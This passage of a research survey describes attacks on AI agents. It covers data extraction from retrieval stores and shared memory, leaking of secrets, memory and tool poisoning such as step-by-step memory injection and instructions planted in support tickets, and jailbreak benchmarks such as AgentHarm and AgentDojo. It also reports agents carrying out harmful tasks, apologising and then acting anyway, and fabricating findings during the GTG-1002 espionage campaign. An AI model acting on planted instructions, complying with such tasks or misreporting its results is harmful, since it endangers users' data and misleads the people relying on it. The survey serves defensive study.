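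To copy a large part of it, the attacker has to keep finding new documents. Suppose that a store holds N documents and that each query retrieves k of them at random. After m queries, the attacker can expect to have seen a share of

1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

If a store holds 1,000 documents and each query returns five, 200 queries could in principle retrieve them all, but 200 random queries would retrieve only 63%. Retrieving 95% would take about 600 random queries. Real queries may do worse, because some documents match many questions and others match almost none. An attacker can use the documents already recovered to work out which topics are missing, and so need fewer queries.

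*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) cites later attacks, including RAG-Thief and IKEA, that reconstructed private records through crafted queries. It also explains why such attacks are harder against agents. A simple retrieval system searches with the user's own words, but an agent selects a tool and then writes its own query, so the attacker's wording may never reach the documents. This makes the attack less predictable, but it is not access control, because neither step checks whether the user may see the result.

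### Memory of past users

Many agents save past requests and solutions and reuse them as examples. If several users share one memory, one user's question can retrieve another's records. An attacker can exploit this to extract records, much as they would from a document store, but these records may include people's conversations, preferences, and facts the agent has gathered about them.

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ADAM*, developed an adaptive way of querying such a memory. Their attack estimates how the stored data is distributed and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose the next query. If a query could return different records with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the result is

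H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A query that is certain to return one particular record has an entropy of zero, while one that could return any of ten equally likely records has an entropy of 3.3 bits. Queries with higher entropy are therefore more likely to return a new record. The attack had success rates of up to 100%, while earlier methods often had low success rates. The 100% figure is the best result across the experiments, so it is little guide to how well the attack would work on a typical agent.

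Giving each user a separate memory prevents one user from reading another's records, but *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that the records can still leak through a tool. When an agent prepares a tool call, its input includes the user's saved history and the tool's description. The model then writes the call's parameters, which go to whoever runs the tool. A hostile tool can therefore collect memories from each of its users separately.

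The paper's attack, SPORE, extracted up to 80.0% of the stored records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. In systems with many users, it could also link records to people's identities through OAuth 2.1, a standard for authorising access to online accounts. Giving each user a separate memory protects users from each other, but it does not protect them from a supplier they all use.

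Deleting a record may not remove the information in it either. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have copied that information into summaries, embeddings or temporary files. The same study found that storing summaries instead of full records substantially reduced extraction and only slightly reduced personalisation. But summaries are safer only if the operator also deletes them on request.

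### Messages between agents

In *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a traveller whose agent arranges a trip with the agents of a hotel and a train company. Each message the traveller's agent sends may put personal details into the input of a model that another company controls.

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how private details spread through groups of four to six agents. One agent received an invented document, such as an adoption certificate, and another, the attacker, tried to learn its contents. The rest were ordinary collaborators. All the agents worked on a question that did not require the private details, exchanging messages for up to ten rounds. The 25 tasks contained 104 private details. The researchers measured the share of these that appeared in the attacker's final message or that another model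 could infer from it.

They compared six ways of connecting the agents, including a chain, a ring, a tree and a fully connected group, in which every agent could read every other's messages. With six copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the fully connected group leaked 25.3% of the details and the chain leaked 13.0%. The difference seems to come almost entirely from the number of steps between the two agents. The chain's average leak rates at each distance were:

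| Steps from the private document to the attacker | Details leaked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Neighbours in the chain leaked about as much as agents in the fully connected group, where everyone is a neighbour. A chain therefore offers no protection if the attacker is next to the agent with the private data. Most leaks happened in the first few rounds, so shortening the conversation would help little unless it were very short.

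The choice of model affected leakage more than the layout did in Liu, Cao and colleagues' results, although they describe layout as the dominant factor. The fully connected group leaked 4.5% when it ran on GPT-4o. At rates that low, differences between layouts were often no larger than the variation between runs. Among types of information, dates, times and places leaked most, names much less, and official identifiers such as social security numbers hardly at all.

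The attacking agent was itself an aligned model, and it often refused when the researchers openly told it to steal personal information, so they had to present the questions as necessary for the shared task. A human attacker with a less restricted model would not have this difficulty. Evidence about groups of agents is still limited, and the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues analysed mostly concerned single agents.

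### Secrets in replies that never mention them

A model can refuse to reveal a secret and still leak it through its replies to other requests. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a random number in the input of eight commercial models and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models ordinary tasks unrelated to the secret and trained a small model to guess the number from the replies. They chose the training numbers themselves, so they knew the right answers.

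| Length of the number | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Whole number recovered 100% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole number recovered 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits recovered from Gemini | 10% |

The researchers attribute the leak to suppression, meaning that a model avoids the value it has to protect. If a model writes many numbers but almost never 47, a reader can guess that 47 is the secret. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more strongly also tended to leak more (a rank correlation of 0.95). The researchers recovered only 5.4% of digits from Opus when it had a one-line instruction to keep the number secret, but 64.3% when it had a long confidentiality policy. An operator who adds more warnings could therefore make this kind of leak worse.

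The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the number is and the operator's instruction singles out the protected value. A general request for discretion gives the model nothing specific to avoid. The table shows only the best result from many combinations of tasks and guessing methods. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked no more than chance for numbers of four digits or more.

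A more realistic danger is that an attacker uses prompt injection to make the model hide the secret in an agreed feature of its reply. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on a personal agent that held a nine-digit US social security number. Direct requests never worked, but their figures imply that this method recovered the whole number in about 74% of trials on Opus and 41% on Gemini. A filter that searched the replies for the number would have missed these leaks.

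### Telling the right person too much

An agent can also cause harm by sending true information to someone its user asked it to contact. Suppose a user has told an assistant about their treatment for depression and later asks it to email their manager about a day off. Mentioning the treatment in the email would breach the user's privacy without breaking any access rule, because the assistant is allowed to read its memory and to write to the manager.

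Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. The relevant facts are whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms the person disclosed it. For example, a diagnosis can properly go from a patient to a doctor but not from the doctor to the patient's employer.

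CIMemories, a 2026 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests whether models follow such norms. It gives the model memories about invented people and tasks for which only some of those memories are relevant. A judge checks whether the reply reveals the others.

Fairoze and colleagues used the benchmark's people and tasks to test Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 personal attributes, such as health conditions and financial events. A judge reading the replies detected an attribute in 8.2% of cases where the person had it and wrongly reported it in 2.4% of cases where the person did not. Open disclosure was therefore uncommon, at least for this model and these attributes.

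A model trained on Opus's replies detected 63.8% of the attributes, more than the judge did, but its reported advantage over chance implies a false alarm rate of about 32%. When the researchers limited it to the judge's false alarm rate, it detected 14.0%. Routine replies therefore carried some information that the judge missed, but too little for a recipient to be sure about any one person.

### Personal details inferred from ordinary text

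Some private information can be exposed without being stored anywhere. Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models can infer personal attributes, such as where someone lives or how much they earn, from ordinary writing. A complaint about a particular tram line may identify a city, and a remark about a school reunion may narrow down an age. People could always make such guesses, but a model can make them for thousands of strangers at little expense. Removing names and addresses does not prevent this, because the clues are in the rest of the text.

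## Planted entries in memory, tools and other agents

The stores that an attacker can read private data from also accept new entries. An attacker who gets a false document into a company's store, or a false record into an agent's memory, can affect people they have never contacted, weeks later. Researchers call this poisoning. An attacker can also poison a tool the agent uses or another agent it exchanges messages with.

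### False documents in a retrieval store

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who wants a question-answering system to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. The attacker can add a few texts to the store, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages, but cannot read the store or query the model. Each planted text has to meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the system must rank the text among those most similar to the target question.
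- **Generation:** the model must give the attacker's answer after reading the text.

These can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a convincing false passage may rank below genuine ones. The researchers therefore joined two parts, P = S ⊕ I. For S, they used the question itself. For I, GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. If a model that read only this passage did not give that answer, GPT-4 tried again. On average, one to three attempts were enough.

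They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. Google's PaLM 2, which read the five texts most similar to each question, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. In stores of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the rates were 99% and 91%. Tests in the first store that used each part alone show that both conditions matter.

| Planted text | Planted share of the texts retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
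|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The 96% also reflects a limit of the experiment: there were five planted texts for five places, so the model hardly ever saw a genuine document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than ones with the correct answer, so a system that read 20 documents per question might resist it. The same paper proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that, according to Srivastava and He (2025) in *MemoryGraft*, needs only one planted text.

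These planted texts contain false statements but no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions won't detect them. The model is working as intended when it answers from the documents supplied. The study used models that are now old and only questions with short factual answers. But a better model would still have little basis for rejecting a claim that all its sources support.

### Records that an agent imitates

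Attacks on an agent's memory differ mainly in how the attacker gets a record into it, because an outsider usually cannot edit the memory directly as they could a wiki.

*AgentPoison* (2024) assumes the most access. The attacker writes records directly into the memory or document store and gets a short trigger phrase into the victim's request. A search program chooses the trigger so that any request containing it lands in a small, separate region of the embedding space, close to the attacker's records. The attack takes effect only when a request contains the trigger. It worked on three agents. Dong, Xu and colleagues object in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) that attackers often cannot write to the memory or alter other people's requests.

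The MINJA attack requires only an ordinary account. It works on agents that keep all users' past requests, and the reasoning that followed, in one shared memory. For each new request, the agents in the study retrieved the three to five most similar records as examples. In one test, the attacker tried to make a hospital agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false note that leads the agent to look under patient B.
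2. The agent reasons accordingly and saves the question with this reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent now has its own earlier record as an example, so it needs less prompting to make the same switch.
4. After several rounds the note is gone, and the agent saves a normal-looking question with the wrong reasoning attached.
5. Another user asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the attacker's records and copies the switch.

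Across six combinations of agent, model and dataset, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the wrong reasoning, and so did 76.8% of the victims' later questions (ranging from 57.0% to 98.9%). But the memories in these tests were tiny, with 10 or 15 attack questions among 30 to 50 ordinary ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, though it stayed above 80% on another set and for a shopping agent. A busy service might store many thousands of records, and these tests are weak evidence about how well the attack would work at that size.

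Srivastava and He planted records in an agent's memory through a document. Their attacker writes a README file, the usual introduction to a software project, with code that the agent runs as it reads. The code saves 110 records of supposedly successful past tasks, ten of which recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on data. The attack needs no trigger, because the agent retrieves the records whenever a later task resembles them. On 12 ordinary tasks, the ten bad records accounted for 23 of the agent's 48 retrievals, although they were only 9% of the store. The agent searched by shared words and by meaning and pooled the results, so a record only had to match in one of these ways.

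The experiment did not measure whether the agent then took the shortcuts. It also assumes an agent that runs code from a stranger's file, which would give an attacker quicker ways to do damage.

### False preferences about tools

A planted record can also change which tools an agent uses. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, had agents save a false preference for a certain tool, then started new sessions with unrelated, harmless tasks. The preference takes effect whenever the agent retrieves it while planning. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each task offered a safe tool and a risky one labeled as harmful.

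With the false preference in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97–100% of trials. A similar entry about the order of steps made them break a required sequence, such as an audit before a transfer, in 53–69% of trials. Neither happened with an empty memory or a harmless entry. Correcting the agent in conversation had no lasting effect, because the entry remained in memory and the agent retrieved it again for the next task. When the system summarised conversations before saving them, only 61–64% of the entries were preserved, but all of those still influenced the agent as intended.

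The attacker in these tests planted the preference by talking to the agent. Developers want an agent with memory to follow stated preferences, at least when they are the user's own. The results therefore show how strongly a stored entry can influence an agent's behavior, but not how easily an outsider could get one stored.

### From one tool result to later sessions

According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an early attempt to plant memories through web pages worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates from memory would have stopped it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a single exposure. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did a series of tasks in one area, such as banking or travel, with a new session for each task so that only memory carried over. The attacker's text appeared once, at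 the end of a tool result in the first session.

Let r be the share of later tasks for which the memory system retrieved any of the planted text, and a the share of those tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The share of all later tasks affected is r · a. The last column gives results for planted text that a second model had improved over several rounds of practice runs.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | r | a | Later tasks affected | With improved text |
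|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored the text, so most of the difference between them came from retrieval. Graphiti keeps whole sessions but returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run the researchers inspected, it had saved the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. Improving the text mainly made agents more likely to act on it. With Letta, the rate at which they did so rose from 24% to 64%.

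Planted text can also multiply. An agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, and later sessions can retrieve this copy along with the original. In A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals that contained planted text included such a copy. With the improved text, 63% did. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement.

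An agent with a long history was much harder to steer. When the researchers mixed tasks from different areas and first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack affected only 0–5% of later tasks. Letta's rate had been the highest in the table, and it dropped to zero. Most of the protection came from the planted text having to outrank many harmless memories. At Memora's 5% rate, at least one later task still went wrong in 45% of runs.

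*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving more text improves an agent's work on long tasks but also gives planted text more ways in. Checking entries as the agent saves them helps against openly malicious records, but *MemPoison* (2026) finds these checks far less effective against other kinds, including records that become harmful only in combination or in a certain context.

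### Tools that carry instructions

A supplier connects tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by running an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. When an agent connects, the server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it takes. The agent loop adds these to the model's input, and later adds whatever the tool returns.

An attacker can put instructions in a tool's description or in its output. A hostile description might tell the model to include a private file with every request. The model may read the description at the start of every session, so it can affect how the model uses other tools even if the model never calls the hostile one. A hostile output reaches the model only after a call, but the tool's supplier may be innocent, since a legitimate email tool returns whatever strangers have written. A description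 can also mislead without giving any instructions. Xu and colleagues cite work in which attackers biased a model's choice of tool just by making the description more attractive.

Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers and agent skills (files of extra instructions). Infosecurity Magazine reported Ox's results for components that the company had already flagged as suspicious.

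| Found in flagged components | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the skills. These percentages don't measure how common hostile tools are overall. If Ox had flagged one server in 100, for example, 22% of the flagged servers would be about one in 450 of all servers. Ox also sells protection against such threats. Still, someone had published these components for others to install, so they are better evidence of real attempts than a laboratory test.

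Many MCP servers are also hard to inspect. Ox reports that 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer cannot check the code or see when it changes. A record of earlier versions would not always help, because 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw.

### Spread between agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated how far one harmful image could spread among up to a million agents that talk to each other. All the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question, and the second agent answered and saved the image.

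The researchers designed an image that agents would tend to choose over the others in their albums. The image would also lead one agent to ask a harmful question and the other to give a harmful answer. They put it in one agent's album, and within 27 to 31 rounds it had reached almost all of the million agents.

The spread follows the mathematics of an epidemic. Let c be the share of agents that hold the image. Let β be the chance that an agent holding it passes it on when it questions one that does not, and γ the chance that a holder loses it in a given round, which happens when newer images push it out of the album. Then

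dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term contains a 2 because there is one pair for every two agents. If β is greater than 2γ, the share of agents holding the image settles at 1 − 2γ/β, even if only one agent held it at the start. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, three-quarters of the agents end up holding the image. If β is 2γ or less, the image dies out. A smaller album raises γ, which slows the spread. Larger populations offer little protection, because the time needed to infect them grows only with the logarithm of their size. At the fastest possible rate, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

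Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that keeps β below the threshold. Their simulation favoured the attacker because every agent ran on the same model and could meet any other. Agents in a company are more likely to have fixed roles and a few regular contacts.

Planted text can do harm without spreading widely, as a test on a commercial product shows. ServiceNow sells software in which agents handle support tickets and can call on each other for help. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how, in late 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni put instructions for AI agents into a ticket. The agent that read the ticket was meant to do a simple task, such as categorizing it. Instead, it called on other agents, such as one that could read customer records and one that could send email, and together they sent out data from someone else's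 ticket.

The agents ran with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator, so the person who wrote the ticket could make use of those permissions. This is another confused deputy problem. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks that only human approval would fix the problem, though it would remove much of the automation. Limiting the agents to what the ticket's author could see would also have blocked this theft. AdExchanger gives no success rate and mentions no real attack of this kind.

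### Abuse outside the laboratory

The clearest case of memory poisoning in real use is a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt contained in the web address. Besides requesting the summary, the prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools existed for making them.

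This is a count of attempts, so it does not show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations. The companies wanted customers, but a thief could use the same route to plant a more harmful instruction.

Criminals do not seem to have taken up memory poisoning widely. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says that most demonstrations still come from researchers. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety because, as Kasabji points out, such an attack may involve no malware or stolen password for security software to find.

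## Users who make an agent carry out harmful tasks

Unlike a third-party attacker, who has to get text in front of an agent, a malicious user can instruct it directly. The user's main obstacle is the model's refusal training. In October 2024, two teams published tests of whether models that refuse harmful requests in conversation also refuse them when they can take actions.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has four versions, which differ in whether they leave out details or include a hint about which tool to use first. A task requires two to eight tools, usually in a fixed order because each tool needs the previous one's output. All 104 tools are simulated. The email tool, for example, reports that it has sent a message but sends nothing.

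The benchmark measures refusal and competence separately. A judge model reads the agent's messages and decides whether it refused. The harm score comes from a human-written checklist for each task, with items such as calling the right tools in the right order or emailing the right address. A model grades only narrow points, such as whether a phishing email is plausible. Agents get partial credit, so one that agrees to everything but does the work badly scores low. Each task also has a harmless counterpart with similar steps, which shows how well the agent works when it has little reason to refuse.

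The team ran the tasks as plain requests and then with a jailbreak template designed for chat models. They had adapted the template slightly, mostly by testing it on a single task, and tried it once per request.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
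| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 83.7% | 6.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% |

A model can get a low harm score because it refuses harmful tasks or because it cannot carry them out. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 38.6% on the harmless tasks, and models in its family often failed to write tool calls in the required format.

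This jailbreak had little effect on the model's capability, although jailbreaks often make chat models less capable. The jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it did not refuse, against 82.0% on the harmless versions. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues made the tasks fairly easy, so the result may not hold for tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

Another attack forced the model to call a tool, using an option that some developers offer. This raised Claude 3 Sonnet's harm score from 20.7% to 42.8% without any change to the request. The method resembles prefilling because it constrains how the reply starts, which leaves the model little room to refuse.

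The team also rewrote some tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these and 50.0% of the agent versions. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% in chat and 88.6% as an agent. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 44 tasks, which would make this last difference three tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, with the jailbreak, refused more often as an agent than in chat.

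### The same model as chatbot and browser agent

The main experiment in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with agents that operate a web browser. It uses 100 harmful requests, each with one version for the chatbot and another for the agent. For example, the chatbot might have to write a manipulative email, while the agent has to write it in a webmail page and send it to a given address. In 53 of the requests, the harm comes from a series of actions, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tests could not affect real people. They first released the study in October 2024 under a different title.

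GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 requests as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent. The next table shows how many requests other agents attempted when asked plainly, and how many they attempted with at least one of five methods: the plain request, three standard jailbreak texts, and rewriting by people.

| Model in the browser agent | Plain request | Any of five methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 100 |
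| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 75 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 75 |

These figures count attempts, whether or not the agent achieved the harmful result, so they are not comparable with AgentHarm's scores. The two versions of a request also differ slightly, because Kumar and colleagues had to add details such as a recipient. This difference could explain a few points of GPT-4o's 62-point gap, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

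In some runs the model wrote an apology and then clicked the button anyway. A judge that matched refusal phrases would have marked these runs as safe.

### Results since 2024

All the models in these two studies are now old, but xAI, which develops the Grok models, has continued to publish AgentHarm results. The rates below, from its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), are the shares of harmful requests that each model went along with when no jailbreak was used.

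| Model | Chat requests | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 without reasoning, November 2025 | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 with reasoning, November 2025 | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 30% |

Grok 4.20 thus refused practically every harmful chat request but complied with almost a third of the agent tasks. The chat requests come from xAI's own collection, though, so the two columns differ in content as well as setting. In a separate automated audit, where another program invented the scenarios, Grok 4.20's rate of cooperation with misuse was 14% in chat and 18% as an agent. Grok 4.1's rate was higher in chat (33%) than as an agent (24%). The large gap between the chat requests and AgentHarm may therefore be partly due to the choice of tasks.

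Coding agents show a similar weakness. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded 1.6 times as often, on average, when a model was turned into a coding agent. In projects with several files, the success rate reached about 75%, and up to a third of the malicious programs ran without changes.

In a more recent test, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, gave agents disguised harmful biology tasks along with routine research on similar subjects. According to xAI, Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, refused 59.2% of the harmful tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model in the test scored above 50% on both. Disguised requests are harder to recognise than AgentHarm's openly malicious ones, and closer to what a careful attacker would write.

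### Why refusals weaken

Kumar and colleagues think that developers' safety training includes too few examples of agents at work, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. Two of their control experiments narrow down the explanation. Models with access to dummy tools refused about as reliably as chatbots, so tool access alone does not break refusals. They also put a Wikipedia page of almost 25,000 tokens before each chat request to imitate a browser agent's long input, and only Gemini became noticeably more compliant.

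The second control does not rule out long inputs as a cause, because the encyclopaedia article is irrelevant to the request. An agent's input contains a growing record of its own actions towards the goal, which may make the next action look like the natural continuation.

Chiang and colleagues, who rebuilt a web agent one part at a time, suggest other causes. Some agents have a model rephrase the user's request before work starts, which can make a harmful goal sound milder or add details the user never supplied. A long list of permitted actions may also make the model focus on choosing an action rather than judging the goal. Their own agent refused outright less often on real websites than on fake ones, which counts against their suspicion that models behave more recklessly on sites that look fake.

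AgentHarm's standard system prompt tells the model to call every tool it needs and not to ask follow-up questions, which favours compliance. Adding two sentences that told the model to refuse malicious requests cut GPT-4o's harm score on plain requests from 48.4% to 16.6%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a similar effect from putting a refusal policy in the system prompt. These models could evidently recognise many of the harmful tasks, and the agent setting had made them less likely to refuse. This remedy is limited, because a malicious user who builds their own agent also writes its system prompt. When xAI's audit used system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20's rate of cooperation rose to 32%.

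The remaining cause is the division of a harmful project into steps. Chu observes that an agent can do harm by combining actions that are each permitted. In AgentHarm and the browser study, the user states the whole malicious goal at the outset, and it stays in the model's input. If the model fails to take that goal into account while filling in a form, better training could help. An attacker can also keep the goal out of the input by giving each small task to a separate session. No single session then contains anything for the model to refuse, and only someone who can see many sessions together could recognise the project.

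Long tasks help the defender in one way, because the model can refuse at any step. If it complies with each of eight steps 95% of the time, independently, it completes all eight only 66% of the time. A late refusal can still stop the task, whereas in chat it may be useless because the harmful information is already on the screen. But an attacker who has split up the work can retry a refused step in a new session.

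### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who split up their task in this way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

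The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then gave separate copies of Claude narrow technical jobs, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a password worked. Security professionals do such jobs routinely. Later jobs included finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, and sorting stolen data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

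Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times arrived at several per second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage.

Most of the targets apparently withstood the attack. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, presenting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were public information, so the operators had to check everything. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company mapped the operation and banned the accounts.

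Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their own records. Chu's survey treats the campaign as real-world confirmation that attackers exploit agents, but adds no evidence beyond Anthropic's report.

The 80–90% figure is the weakest part of Anthropic's account because Anthropic did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. High request rates show that the requests were automated, but an ordinary script can also send requests quickly, and the attackers had built a substantial program around Claude. Anthropic describes Claude in one place as the system that divided the attack into tasks, and in another as an engine inside a larger system that kept track of the attack. The difference matters for refusals because a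 copy of Claude that planned the tasks had much more evidence of the attack's purpose than one that only received a password to test. The claim that Claude carried out long stretches of the intrusions is more believable than any exact percentage, because it fits what Anthropic could observe directly in its logs.

### Labour as well as information

Baek and colleagues point out that many failures of a standalone model end with its output unless a person or another program acts on it. Someone who gets a fraudulent email from a chatbot still has to find the victims, send the messages and deal with the replies. An agent can do these jobs itself and a search engine cannot, so the objection that a search engine offers the same information as a jailbreak is much weaker for agents.

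GTG-1002 illustrates the difference well because the attackers used little secret knowledge. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools that anyone can download. They gained hours of skilled work that needed only minutes of their attention. At ten minutes of review per hour of Claude's work, the least favourable ratio in Anthropic's example, one operator could supervise about six such runs at once.

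A jailbreak can also be worth more when the model works as an agent. In the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. That is too much to pay for an answer available online, but it could be well worth paying for a method that yields days of technical work.

A similar objection applies to labour, which also has substitutes. Criminals can hire people, and ordinary programs have long scanned networks for weaknesses. Anthropic does not estimate what the same attackers could have done in the same time without the model, which is the right comparison. It does argue that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that, because the group was well resourced and could build its own software and tell a working password from an invented one.

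## How often attacks on agents succeed

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often planted instructions hijack an agent. It runs the agent in a simulated office workspace, Slack messaging account, travel agency or bank, so that a hijacked agent can't harm anyone. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through this benchmark to check whether security comparisons between models hold across different attack surfaces.

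### AgentDojo

Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
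| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The software puts the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. It uses only places the agent has to read to finish the user's task, so the results do not measure how often an agent would encounter the text in normal use. After each run, a program checks the environment's state, such as whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

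The benchmark gives three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success |
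|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

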